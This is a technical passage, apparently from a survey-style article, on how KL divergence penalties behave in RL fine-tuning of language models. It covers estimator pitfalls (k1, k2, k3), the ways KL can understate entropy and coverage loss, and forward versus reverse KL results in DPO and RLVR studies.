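
Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out what the first route optimises. In the two-response example, let the policy's single parameter be the log-odds of A. The true gradient of the KL is then 0.121, and differentiating each estimator gives these averages:

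| Estimator in the loss | Average gradient | Quantity with this gradient |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | None: the term adds only noise |
| k2 | 0.121 | KL(policy \|\| reference), as intended |
| k3 | 0.200 | KL(reference \|\| policy) |

So only k2 has the correct gradient, even though its value is biased and the other two estimators are unbiased. Tang and Munos say the incorrect gradients may affect TRL and Open Instruct, two open-source training projects, and the published pseudocode of GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO is a variant of PPO that drops the value function and scores each response against others to the same prompt. Its KL penalty is usually k3 in the loss.

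With k3 in the loss, a one-step choice among responses no longer leads to the exponential tilt π\*. Tang and Munos give the optimum as

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. For the earlier example with rewards 0, 1 and 2, at β = 0.1, this policy leaves 5.5% of its probability on the two lower-reward responses. The intended policy leaves less than 0.01%. Two papers can thus both report "a KL penalty with β = 0.1" and train towards quite different policies.

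An early token in a sequence affects which tokens follow, and therefore their KL. A loss that sums separate token penalties ignores this effect, so it can be wrong for the sequence even if each token's gradient is correct. Token-level k3 also uses the forward KL at each position but takes the positions from the policy's own responses. Tang and Munos show that the result is not even a partial gradient of any standard sequence-level divergence.

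How much this matters depends on how far the policy moves. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems, k3 in the loss and the correct token-level gradient gave similar reward–KL curves. They suspect that the two directions of KL are nearly equal when both are small. With k1 in the loss, KL was highest for the same reward, as expected from a penalty that does nothing. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting far from it. k3 in the loss reduced the KL only slightly, while gradients that included the effect on later tokens reduced it fastest.

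*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared placing the KL estimators in the reward and in the loss, using RLVR on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training was stable with k1 in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, but often unstable with k1 in the loss. With k3 in the reward, accuracy partly or completely collapsed. Training with k3 in the loss was stable but gave lower accuracy than k1 in the reward. For Qwen at β = 0.05, this relative difference averaged 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science questions outside the training domain.

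During the Qwen runs, entropy stayed lower with k1 in the reward, while the forward KL stayed lower with k3 in the loss. The estimator could therefore confound any experiment on KL penalties and diversity.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that moving the KL penalty into the reward does not fix GRPO, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, and a penalty inside the reward alters both. After this normalization, they instead add a correction made up of the log-ratios of the current and all later tokens. In mathematical reasoning, their method produced higher entropy and less drift from the reference model than the usual penalties in the loss, and it improved pass@16 in their main large-model setting.

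### What must match before two values are compared

Two KL values are comparable only if they were measured with the same unit, direction of KL, reference model, prompts and sampling temperature, and on responses of similar length. Changing any one of these can change KL more than switching training methods does.

**Unit and response length.** Some papers report the KL of a whole response and others report the average per token. At 0.01 nats per token, a 100-token response has a KL of 1 nat and a 1,000-token response has a KL of 10 nats. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) uses the chain rule to show that total KL grows with length when the per-token average is fixed. Capping response length excludes any KL from tokens that would have come after the cap.

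Per-token averages are also ambiguous. Suppose one response has 10 tokens and 1 nat of KL, and another has 1,000 tokens and 10 nats. The mean of the two per-token averages is 0.055, but the total KL divided by the total number of tokens is 0.011. Standard GRPO divides each response's penalty by its length, so one nat spread over 1,000 tokens is penalized a tenth as much as one nat spread over 100.

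Preference training often changes response length. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), DPO models trained with a smaller β wrote longer answers. DPO runs with a length penalty at β = 0.05 and 0.01 matched the average length of ordinary runs at β = 0.5 but had a higher KL, and length and KL were only weakly correlated across runs. Length therefore cannot explain all differences in KL, but it has to be reported with them. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) found that SimPO, a preference method without a reference model, wrote the shortest responses and, at its best settings, also had a lower KL from the SFT model than DPO. If that KL is a total per response, SimPO's shorter responses may account for part of the difference.

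**Sampling temperature.** The estimators assume that the samples come from the distribution whose probabilities enter the formula. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* notes that k3 estimates neither direction of KL on tokens from any other source. At temperature 0.5, the policy in the two-response example produces A 98.8% of the time instead of 90%. If the code uses the temperature-1 probabilities on those samples, k1 averages 0.235 and k3 averages 0.040, while the true KL at temperature 1 is 0.116. Correcting the policy's probabilities for the temperature gives 0.301, and correcting both models' gives 0.123. Both corrected values are valid KLs, but they describe different pairs of distributions.

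A KL from the SFT model and a KL from the pretrained base measure distance from different starting points, and neither can be converted into the other. The direction needs to be given as a formula because the names vary. Tang and Munos use "reverse KL" for KL(reference || policy), which Shah and colleagues call the forward KL. *Features as Rewards* (2026) reports both directions per token, each on completions from the model that comes first in the formula, so the two numbers also cover different text.

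### What an average over prompts hides

Suppose training moves the policy by 10 nats on 5% of prompts and leaves it unchanged on the rest. The average KL is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 nats, the same as for a policy that moves by 0.5 nats on every prompt. But at 10 nats, a policy can always give the same response to a prompt even if the reference model gives that response only about once in 22,000 samples. At 0.5 nats, it can do this only if the reference model already gives that response at least 61% of the time.

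The average also depends on which prompts are in the test. In the uneven case, the KL of a randomly chosen prompt has a standard deviation of about 2.2 nats, so an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.22. Two evaluations of the same model on different prompts could easily give 0.3 and 0.7. Drawing more responses per prompt would not reduce this uncertainty, which comes from the choice of prompts. Two models should therefore be compared on the same prompts. A histogram of KL by prompt would show whether a small average reflects small changes everywhere or large changes on a few prompts.

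## How small the KL can be while entropy collapses

Pan and colleagues argue that a policy can satisfy the KL-penalised objective by concentrating on a few high-reward responses, because this need not move it far from the reference model in KL. They don't quantify how far it must move, but for a single prompt we can calculate exactly how much KL a given loss of entropy requires.

### The cost of always giving the same response

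If a policy always gives response y, the sum that defines the KL has only one term, and

KL = −log π_ref(y)

The KL depends only on the reference model's probability for y, while the entropy also depends heavily on how the reference model distributes the remaining probability.

Suppose the reference model gives one answer a probability of 0.5 and shares the other half equally among a million answers. Its entropy is log 2 + 0.5 · log 10⁶ ≈ 7.6 nats. A policy that always gives the common answer has zero entropy, and its KL from the reference is log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. With a billion rare answers instead of a million, the policy would lose 11.1 nats of entropy, and the KL would still be 0.69.

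The KL misses most of the loss because the cross-entropy falls as well. Silva (2017), in *Shannon Entropy Estimation in ∞-Alphabets from Convergence Results*, writes the entropy loss as a sum of the two:

H(π_ref) − H(π) = KL(π || π_ref) + G

where G is the fall in cross-entropy since the policy equalled the reference model. In the example with a million rare answers, G is 7.60 − 0.69 = 6.91 nats, so the KL accounts for only 9% of the lost entropy. G is easy to estimate, since it only requires scoring samples from both models with the reference model.

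A policy can also keep a whole set A of responses and drop all others. If it preserves the reference model's proportions within A, every remaining response becomes more likely by the same factor, 1/π_ref(A), and

KL = −log π_ref(A)

No policy that stays within A has a lower KL. Changing the proportions inside A adds a second KL term, which cannot be negative.

Suppose the reference model responds to a story prompt with ten types of story equally often. Keeping only one type gives a KL of log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, about what the usual formula gives for best-of-26 sampling. Dropping one of the ten types gives −log 0.9 ≈ 0.105 nats. Dropping the least likely responses that together make up 1% of the probability gives about 0.01 nats, whether there are five of them or five billion, so a model can lose many rare solutions with very little KL.

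### The cheapest way to lose entropy

A policy need not drop any response to lose entropy. It can also make likely responses more likely and unlikely ones less so. The cheapest way of doing this is to raise every reference probability to a power q above 1 and renormalise:

π_q(y) = π_ref(y)^q / M_q, where M_q = Σ π_ref(y)^q

Bercher (2012), in *A simple probabilistic construction yielding generalized entropies and divergences*, proves that this tempered reference has the lowest KL of all distributions with the same entropy. The proof needs one identity, which holds for any policy π and follows from writing out the logarithm of π_q:

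KL(π || π_q) = q · KL(π || π_ref) + (q − 1) · H(π) + log M_q

For policies of equal entropy, the last two terms are constant, so the KL from the reference model is lowest when the left side is zero, which happens only at π = π_q. The identity also implies that any policy with lower entropy than π_q has a higher KL from the reference model than π_q does.

The table applies this to the reference model with one common answer and a million rare ones.

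| Power q | Probability of the common answer | Entropy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference) | 0.50 | 7.60 | 0 |
| 1.05 | 0.67 | 5.25 | 0.056 |
| 1.1 | 0.80 | 3.28 | 0.19 |
| 1.2 | 0.94 | 1.05 | 0.47 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 0.69 |

The first nats of entropy lost add the least KL. At q = 1.05, the policy has lost 2.35 nats of entropy at a KL of 0.056, a ratio of 42 to 1. KL is this small because it grows only with the square of a small change in the policy, which is also why reward follows a square-root law.

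The tempered reference is also a point on a reward–KL frontier. If the reward of a response is its log-probability under the reference model, the exponential tilt exp(r/β) equals π_ref^(1/β), and the best policy is π_q with q = 1 + 1/β. A reward that only favours typical text would therefore move the policy along the path on which entropy falls fastest per nat of KL.

Raising whole-response probabilities to a power differs from lowering the sampling temperature, which sharpens the distribution one token at a time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that only the whole-response version preserves the ranking of responses by probability. The two can also move entropy in opposite directions. Suppose a response starts with A (probability 0.6) or B (probability 0.4), and that A has ten equally likely continuations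 but B has only one, so the single most likely response starts with B. Squaring the whole-response probabilities (q = 2) raises the probability of B to 0.82 and lowers entropy from 2.05 to 0.90 nats, at a KL of 0.36. With a token temperature of 0.5, the probability of A rises to 0.69 because A is the likelier first token, and entropy increases to 2.21 nats.

### Equal KL, unequal entropy

Suppose the reference model gives one answer a probability of 0.5 and each of fifty others 0.01. Its entropy is 2.65 nats. A policy that always gives the common answer has a KL of −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69 nats. A policy that never gives the common answer and chooses evenly among the other fifty gives each a probability of 0.02, twice the reference model's, so its KL is also log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. But their entropies are 0 and log 50 ≈ 3.9 nats, respectively.

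Both policies would sit at the same position on the horizontal axis of a reward–KL plot, although training has removed all the entropy in one case and added 1.3 nats in the other. They differ in cross-entropy, which is 0.69 nats for the policy that repeats the common answer and log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats for the one that avoids it. Their entropies, 0 and 3.9 nats, are the lowest possible and nearly the highest possible for 51 answers (log 51 ≈ 3.93), so for this reference model we can infer practically nothing about entropy from a KL of 0.69.

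At a given KL, raising the reference model to a power above 1 gives the lowest possible entropy and raising it to a power below 1 gives the highest, by the same identity. Two proposals for more diverse models use powers below 1. Pan and colleagues maximise entropy under limits on reward and KL, and their formula contains the reference model raised to a power between 0 and 1. Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into entropy and cross-entropy, weight them by α and β respectively, and get a policy that contains π_ref^(β/α). The ordinary penalty has α = β, so the power is 1. When α is larger than β, the power is below 1, which flattens the reference model before the reward tilts it.

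### When a small KL does protect entropy

The examples so far all rely on a reference model that has one very likely answer. Without such an answer, KL does set a floor under the entropy. Define the min-entropy of the reference model as the negative log-probability of its most likely response:

H_min(π_ref) = −log max π_ref(y)

Every response has a negative log-probability of at least H_min under the reference model. The cross-entropy is an average of these values over the policy's samples, so it is at least H_min too. Since entropy is cross-entropy minus KL,

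H(π) ≥ H_min(π_ref) − KL(π || π_ref)

If the reference model is uniform over N responses, the cross-entropy is log N for every policy, and the inequality becomes an equation: entropy = log N − KL. With a thousand equally likely responses, a KL of 2.3 nats always leaves an entropy of 4.6 nats. This is the one case where KL exactly measures lost diversity, as it is commonly taken to do.

For other reference models, the floor can be far too low. In the example with a million rare answers, H_min is 0.69 nats. At a KL of 0.19, the floor guarantees an entropy of only 0.50, whereas the table shows that the true minimum is 3.28. Bercher's identity provides better floors. Since KL(π || π_q) cannot be negative, every q above 1 gives

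H(π) ≥ H_q(π_ref) − [q/(q − 1)] · KL(π || π_ref)

Here H_q = −log(M_q)/(q − 1) is the Rényi entropy of order q, which gives more weight to likely responses as q grows. For q = 2, it is the negative log-probability that two independent samples are identical. The floor in the example rises to 1.00 for q = 2 and to 3.28, the true minimum, for q = 1.1. As q goes to infinity, the formula becomes the min-entropy floor.

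If the most likely response to a prompt has a probability of e⁻⁵⁰ under the reference model, a KL of 5 nats leaves at least 45 nats of entropy. But if the reference model gives a stock refusal 20% of the time, its min-entropy is at most 1.6 nats, however varied the other 80% of responses are. The min-entropy of a language model is also hard to establish. Finding a response with a probability of e⁻²⁰ proves that the min-entropy is at most 20 nats, but the search may have missed a more likely response.

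The floor also holds for averages, so average entropy is at least average min-entropy minus average KL. Some prompts can still have lost all their variety when the average floor is high, just as they can when average KL is low.

### The continuity bound

A different guarantee uses the total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two models' probabilities. It equals the largest amount by which the models can disagree about the probability of any set of responses. Pinsker's inequality limits it:

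TV ≤ √(KL/2)

At a KL of 0.01 nats, TV is at most 0.071, so the probability of any kind of response, however we define it, can change by at most 7.1 percentage points. A story type that the reference model writes 20% of the time will still make up at least 12.9% of the policy's stories. This bound protects common kinds of response, and it holds for any reference model.

It says much less about entropy. Sason (2012), in *Entropy Bounds for Discrete Random Variables via Maximal Coupling*, gives a short proof of a bound that he credits to Zhang. For M possible responses,

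|H(π) − H(π_ref)| ≤ TV · log(M − 1) + h(TV)

where h(t) = −t log t − (1 − t) log(1 − t) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability t. The proof draws one response from each model in such a way that the two agree as often as possible. They then differ with probability TV. Someone who sees one response lacks at most h(TV) nats of information about whether the other differs and, if it does, at most log(M − 1) nats about which response it is. The difference in entropy cannot exceed this remaining uncertainty.

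For 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, log M is 100 · log 50,000 ≈ 1,082 nats. A KL of 0.01 then permits an entropy loss of

0.0707 · 1,082 + 0.26 ≈ 77 nats

The inequalities behind this number are close to tight. Suppose a reference model gives one response a probability of 0.465 and divides the rest equally among all other strings of 100 tokens. A policy that raises this probability to 0.535 and scales down the others proportionally has a KL of 0.0098, but its entropy is about 504 nats, down from 580. The example is unrealistic because the reference model produces random strings more than half the time. If only e¹⁰⁰ responses were possible, entropy could fall by at most 7.3 nats at the same KL.

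A complete collapse at a KL of 0.01 is possible only if the reference model already gives one response about 99% of the time. The reference model's entropy is then at most 10.9 nats, which it reaches if the remaining 1% is spread evenly over all other strings. A user who draws a few samples would hardly notice the collapse, because the reference model already gave the same response nearly every time.

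Sason tightens the bound for policies whose changes are spread over many responses, but this helps little for text. If no single response accounts for more than a thousandth of the TV, the limit of 77 nats drops by only 0.5 nats. Ho and Yeung (2010), in *The interplay between entropy and variational distance*, also derive bounds from the variational distance and the number of possible outcomes. They show how to find the lowest-entropy distribution within a given distance by moving probability from the rarest responses to the most likely one.

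The continuity bound does not rule out entropy collapse at the KLs that preference training often reaches, such as the 6 and 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for. From 2 nats upwards, the upper limit it uses for TV, √(KL/2), is at least 1, and TV never exceeds 1 anyway.

### Why no general conversion from KL to entropy exists

The continuity bound grows with log M, so it gives no finite limit when responses can have any length. Yeung (2019), in *Refinement of Two Fundamental Tools in Information Theory*, explains that he and Ho proved entropy to be discontinuous everywhere when the number of possible outcomes is infinite. Two distributions can then be arbitrarily close and still differ in entropy by any amount.

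Yeung illustrates this with a child hiding in a shopping mall that has one blue room and several green ones. The child is in the blue room with probability 0.5 in a mall with 2 green rooms, and with probability 0.742 in a mall with 4,096 much smaller green rooms. Guessing the blue room is therefore right more often in the second mall, even though the child's location has higher entropy there (2.72 nats against 1.04). If we treat each mall as a reference model and "always blue" as the policy, the KL is lower in the second mall (0.30 nats against 0.69), but the policy loses more than twice as much entropy.

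The same construction can make the entropy loss arbitrarily large while the KL approaches zero. Let the reference model give one response a probability of 1 − ε and share the remaining ε equally among e^(1/ε²) others. The policy that always gives the common response has a KL of about ε and loses more than 1/ε nats of entropy. At ε = 0.01, it loses more than 100 nats at a KL of about 0.01. A finite set of responses is enough for this, since a vocabulary of 50,000 allows more than e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ responses of 925 tokens.

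In this construction, the policy stays the same and the reference models change. Silva distinguishes this from the case in which the reference model stays the same and the policies approach it. Yeung's theorem for a fixed reference distribution concerns policies whose KL goes to zero while their entropy stays above the reference's by a constant. If the fixed reference model has finite entropy, the policies' entropy cannot stay below the reference's by a constant as the KL goes to zero. The Rényi entropy H_q approaches the ordinary entropy as q approaches 1, so we can choose a q for which the floor in the previous section starts just below the reference model's entropy. A small enough KL then prevents the policy's entropy from falling much below the reference's.

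For any one reference model, the possible entropy loss shrinks to zero as the KL does. But how small the KL must be to limit the loss depends on the model, so no single threshold, such as 0.1 nats, guarantees that diversity is preserved for every reference model.

Extra assumptions can restore a general bound. *From Classical to Quantum* (2021) extends Sason's proof to infinitely many outcomes by limiting their mean. For text, the simplest such assumption is a cap on length, but the 77 nats above already assume a cap of 100 tokens. Yeung instead defines closeness as the sum of the KL and the absolute difference in entropy. For preference training, this means reporting the entropy of both models next to the KL.

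### How a theme can collapse while the wording stays varied

Even a policy with high entropy may have little to say. Sort all responses into types, for example by the theme of a story, the format of an answer or the final result of a calculation. The chain rule divides the KL between these choices and the rest:

KL(responses) = KL(types) + average KL(wording within a type)

where the average is over the policy's types. Neither term on the right can be negative, so the KL between the two distributions over types is never larger than the KL between the distributions over whole responses. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which holds that no way of sorting or summarising samples can make two distributions easier to tell apart.

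Suppose again that the reference model writes ten types of story equally often. Each story is 500 tokens long, and the wording of each type has 200 nats of entropy, so the total entropy is 202.3 nats. A policy that writes only one type, with the same distribution of wordings as the reference model, has a KL of 2.3 nats, or 0.0046 per token. Its entropy is 200 nats, a drop of 1.1%, so its samples still differ in wording even though they all tell the same type of story.

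Collapse of the wording requires a far larger KL than collapse onto a single type. Suppose a policy keeps all ten types but always uses the same text for each. If even the most likely text of a type has a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ within that type, the KL is at least 100 nats. A KL of 5 nats therefore rules out this collapse, but is more than enough for collapse onto a single type. The two differ so much because a story has a few plausible themes but an astronomical number of plausible wordings.

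Developers who monitor entropy during training may also miss the loss of types. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with random rewards, distinguishes between the average entropy per token, the entropy of whole responses, and the entropy of the answers extracted from them. In the story example, the average entropy per token falls only from 0.405 to 0.400 nats, while the entropy of the types falls from 2.3 to 0. If the opening word determines the type, all 2.3 nats of KL come from just one of the 500 tokens.

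*When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) describes an extreme case in flow-based generators, which turn random noise into outputs such as images. During reinforcement learning, these models add noise on a fixed schedule, so the policy's entropy stays constant. Their outputs still converge on a narrow high-reward region and come to look alike, and constraining the entropy cannot prevent this because the entropy never changes.

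If the reference model makes separate choices independently, the KL from fixing each one adds up. Always choosing the same one of ten equally likely themes adds 2.3 nats, always using a first-person narrator that the reference model uses half the time adds 0.69, and always ending happily when the reference model does so in 70% of stories adds 0.36. The total is 3.35 nats, or 0.0067 per token. Names can also collapse. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, a DPO model's two stories about a doctor differ in wording, but both call her Amelia and give her an ailing father. If the reference model chose that name in 5% of its stories, always choosing it would add 3.0 nats.

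The min-entropy floor also applies to types, where it is more informative. The entropy of the policy's types is at least the min-entropy of the reference model's types minus the KL. With ten equally likely types, a KL of 0.5 nats leaves at least 1.8 nats of entropy, equivalent to about six equally likely types. If the KL is above 2.3 nats, the bound no longer guarantees any entropy. A KL of 6 nats is enough to single out one type from 400 equally likely ones, but it could also come entirely from changes in wording, with every type kept.

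Sorting samples from both models into types, then computing the KL and the entropy from the counts, shows which of these has happened. This takes far fewer samples than estimating the entropy of whole texts, because there are few types. If the reference model writes a type 10% of the time, the chance that 100 of its samples include none of that type is less than 1 in 30,000, so the type's absence from 100 samples of the policy is strong evidence that training has made it rarer.

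## Coverage, and the direction of the KL divergence

A policy can drop a rare type of response with almost no increase in KL. Few readers will miss one of many possible themes for a story, but a policy that drops the only method for solving a certain kind of problem can no longer solve those problems. Coverage is the probability that a policy keeps on each kind of good response, including the kinds that the reference model rarely gives.

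### How coverage differs from entropy

Suppose three methods solve a mathematics problem. The reference model uses them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and the wording of each has 5 nats of entropy, so the total entropy is 5.9 nats. After training, the policy uses only the most common method, but its wording varies more, with 7 nats of entropy. The total entropy has risen even though the policy has lost two of the three methods.

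A policy can also have low entropy and good coverage. One that uses one method 97% of the time and three others 1% of the time each has only 0.17 nats of entropy over methods. Yet any given method has at least a 99.3% chance of appearing in 500 samples.

*The Coverage Principle* (Fan Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes coverage as the probability mass that a pretrained model places on high-quality responses, and argues that this mass is necessary and sufficient for post-training and best-of-n sampling to succeed. It is necessary because good responses take many samples to find when their probability is low. If their total probability is p, about 3/p samples are needed for a 95% chance of drawing at least one, which is 300 samples at p = 1% and 30,000 at p = 0.01%. Reinforcement learning also has to sample good responses. In GRPO, the reward gives no training signal on a question when all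 responses in a group are wrong, which happens 92% of the time with p = 1% and groups of eight.

Fan Chen and colleagues also argue that next-token prediction implicitly optimises for coverage, and that coverage generalises faster than cross-entropy, which can predict later performance poorly. Next-token prediction, like SFT, minimises a forward KL, whereas preference training penalises the reverse KL, which does much less to preserve coverage.

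To compare a policy's coverage with the reference model's, we can measure how much of the reference model's probability lies on responses that the policy has made at least N times rarer:

L_N = P( π_ref(y)/π(y) ≥ N ), with y drawn from the reference model

If L₁₀₀ is 0.01, 1% of the reference model's samples are now at least 100 times less likely. For long texts, computing L_N over types of response makes more sense, because a change of wording can make a single text 100 times less likely even when the model still uses the method behind it.

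### A method that the reference model uses 1% of the time

Suppose the reference model uses a certain method in 1% of its responses to a problem. The method always works, and no other method does. The probability that the reference model solves the problem at least once in 100 attempts (pass@100) is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. If the policy drops the method and keeps the relative probabilities of all other responses the same, the reverse KL is −log 0.99 ≈ 0.01 nats, the forward KL is infinite, and pass@100 is zero.

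The table shows what happens on the way there.

| Share of responses using the method | Reverse KL | Forward KL | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (reference) | 0 | 0 | 63% |
| 0.5% | 0.0015 | 0.0019 | 39% |
| 0.1% | 0.0067 | 0.014 | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.0095 | 0.036 | 1.0% |
| 0.000001% | 0.0101 | 0.128 | 0.0001% |
| 0 | 0.0101 | infinite | 0 |

The last row is an idealisation, because a language model's output layer gives every token a probability above zero. A trained policy is more likely to resemble the row above it, where the method has become a million times rarer and is useless in practice, but the forward KL is only 0.13 nats. As the method becomes rarer, the reverse KL levels off at 0.01 nats, whereas the forward KL keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of the rarity. A small forward KL therefore does not prove that a rare method has survived.

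The forward KL does put a limit on L_N. The policy gives the responses counted in L_N a total probability of at most L_N/N. By the data-processing inequality, the KL over all responses is at least the KL over the two groups "counted" and "not counted", which gives

KL(π_ref || π) ≥ L_N · (log N − 1)

At a forward KL of 0.01 nats, at most 0.28% of the reference model's probability can lie on responses that the policy makes 100 times rarer. A reverse KL of 0.01 nats allows the policy to assign zero probability to responses that held 1% of the reference model's probability.

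### Lost coverage and pass@k

Pass@k can reveal lost coverage even while average accuracy improves. On a test of ten problems, the starting model might solve nine in 40% of attempts and the tenth in 2%. After training, it might solve the nine in 70% of attempts and never solve the tenth. Pass@1 would rise from 36% to 63%, but pass@256 would fall from 99.9% to 90%.

A fall in pass@k at large k is therefore good evidence that a policy has lost coverage of some problems. A steady pass@k is weaker evidence that nothing was lost, because a policy that drops four of five working methods for a problem can still solve it every time. At smaller k, pass@k can also fall without a loss of coverage. If a problem's success rate drops from 10% to 3%, pass@16 on that problem falls from about 81% to 39%, but more attempts would still solve it.

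### Other divergences in DPO

Early work on the direction of KL measured entropy and wording instead of coverage. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, extended DPO to other divergences. With u = π(y)/π_ref(y), an f-divergence is the average of f(u) over the reference model's samples, for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. The reverse KL has f(u) = u log u and the forward KL has f(u) = −log u. Their method, f-DPO, rests on a proof that for a class of such functions the best policy satisfies

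r(y) = β f′(u) + constant

Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss over pairs, as in DPO. For the reverse KL, f′(u) = log u + 1, which gives the ordinary DPO loss. For the forward KL, f′(u) = −1/u.

The direction of the KL divergence changes how far a preference moves the policy. Suppose two responses have a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.1. Under the reverse KL, the odds between them must shift by a factor of e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000. Under the forward KL, the policy can meet the same reward gap by making the rejected response 11 times rarer and leaving the preferred one unchanged.

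Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue and drew 25 responses to each test prompt. Reverse KL gave an alignment accuracy of 67.2% and an entropy of 12.25, while forward KL gave 54.3% and 13.01. Self-BLEU, which measures how much wording the responses share, was 0.880 with reverse KL and 0.834 with forward KL. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which averages the KL of each model from an equal mixture of the two, gave 66.8% and 12.31, close to the reverse KL results.

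If accuracy means picking the preferred response of a pair, guessing would score 50%, so the forward-KL model had learned little from the preferences. It may have stayed diverse partly because training changed it less. All the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test of 256 pairs and a standard error of about 3 points. The gap between forward and reverse KL is much larger than that, but the gap between JS and reverse KL is only one pair.

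The f-DPO loss, like the DPO loss, depends only on the responses in the dataset, so changing the divergence adds no constraint on the probability the policy assigns to the reference model's other responses.

### Rehearsing what the reference model could already solve

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested the direction of KL in RLVR, where pass@k makes lost coverage visible. In its method, DPH-RL, the starting model answers every training question eight times. The questions it nearly always gets right (at least six times out of eight for Llama, seven for Qwen) form a "near-perfect" set. On this set, the policy trains only to stay close to the starting model, using correct answers that the starting model produced before training began. On all other questions, the policy trains on reward alone.

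With the forward KL, this second part amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own earlier answers. Li and colleagues describe it as rehearsal.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries on the BIRD dataset and tested it on BIRD, a second query benchmark called Spider, and six mathematics tests. The mathematics column averages pass@k for k between 8 and 64. The α-divergences in the table form a family that runs from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1.

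| Training | BIRD, single greedy answer | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| GRPO with reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| α = 0.2 | 60.1 | 69.1 | 80.1 | 57.9 |
| α = 0.8 | 60.5 | 70.4 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| DPH-RL with forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
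| DPH-RL with JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On BIRD, forward and reverse KL did equally well, and every trained model in the table scored below the starting model at pass@16. Outside the training data, reverse KL lost 12.6 points on Spider and 11.9 on mathematics, while forward KL lost 7.5 on Spider and none on mathematics.

When Li and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, the result depended on the model. Llama's average pass@k fell from 55.1 to 49.6 with reverse KL and to 54.4 with forward KL. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average rose from 65.4 to 68.0 with reverse KL and to 70.4 with forward KL. With reverse KL, however, Qwen's pass@64 on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, fell from 56.7% to 40.0%.

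Of the problems that the Llama starting model had solved within eight attempts, models trained with reverse KL or without a penalty still solved only about 85%. With reverse KL, this share stayed high on BIRD but dropped to about the level of GRPO on Spider. Some of the loss is due to chance, because even an unchanged model would fail on some of these problems the second time. For example, a model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts has only a 57% chance of solving it in eight new attempts. The differences between methods are therefore more informative than their distance from 100%.

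Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of coverage, using a model they had built to write database queries in five styles. After training it further, they drew 32 answers to each question and counted the styles. With reverse KL, most outputs collapsed into a single style, whereas forward KL preserved considerably more of the variety. The exponential tilt leaves equally rewarded styles in the reference model's proportions, so the reverse-KL objective alone does not require this collapse. Either the styles differed in how often they were correct, or the training process favoured one of them.

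Besides the direction of KL, DPH-RL changes which questions carry the penalty and which model supplies the responses. Its general loss also covers the α-divergences, which help to separate these factors. On mathematics, α = 0.2, which is close to reverse KL, scores 57.9 against 48.5 for the reverse-KL baseline. This is three-quarters of the gap between the baseline and forward KL, so most of that gap probably comes from the rehearsal. On Spider, α = 0.2 brought no gain over the baseline, and pass@16 rose only as α approached 1, which suggests that the direction mattered there.

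The size of the rehearsal set also matters, since more rehearsal preserved more coverage but left less room for improvement. With JS and only the 692 questions that the starting model answered correctly all eight times, pass@16 was 73.5 on BIRD and 87.2 on Spider. When Li and colleagues used all 8,958 questions for both parts of the training, pass@16 rose to 76.6 on BIRD, above the starting model, and to 90.3 on Spider. But accuracy on a single greedy answer fell to 57.4, below plain GRPO.

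### Better results with reverse KL

Yao and colleagues found the opposite ordering when they compared the two directions within FRPO, their variant of GRPO that penalizes each token for the KL of the tokens after it. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 12,000 mathematics problems and used the k3 estimator for both directions. The table gives pass@16 in per cent.

| Test | Before training | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
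|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 69.7 | 75.6 | 84.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.9 | 22.3 | 32.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.2 | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 52.8 | 70.6 | 79.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.8 | 53.1 | 58.6 |
| MinervaMath | 36.0 | 46.4 | 48.0 |

Reverse KL was better on five of the six tests. Yao and colleagues suggest that forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful for mathematics.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Pass@16 rose on every test with both KL directions, so the experiment mainly measures how much a weak model learned. Li and colleagues' Llama runs, where pass@k fell, started from a model that could already solve more problems. A model that improves on most problems may still have lost the ability to solve some others, but such a large rise in the average would hide those losses.

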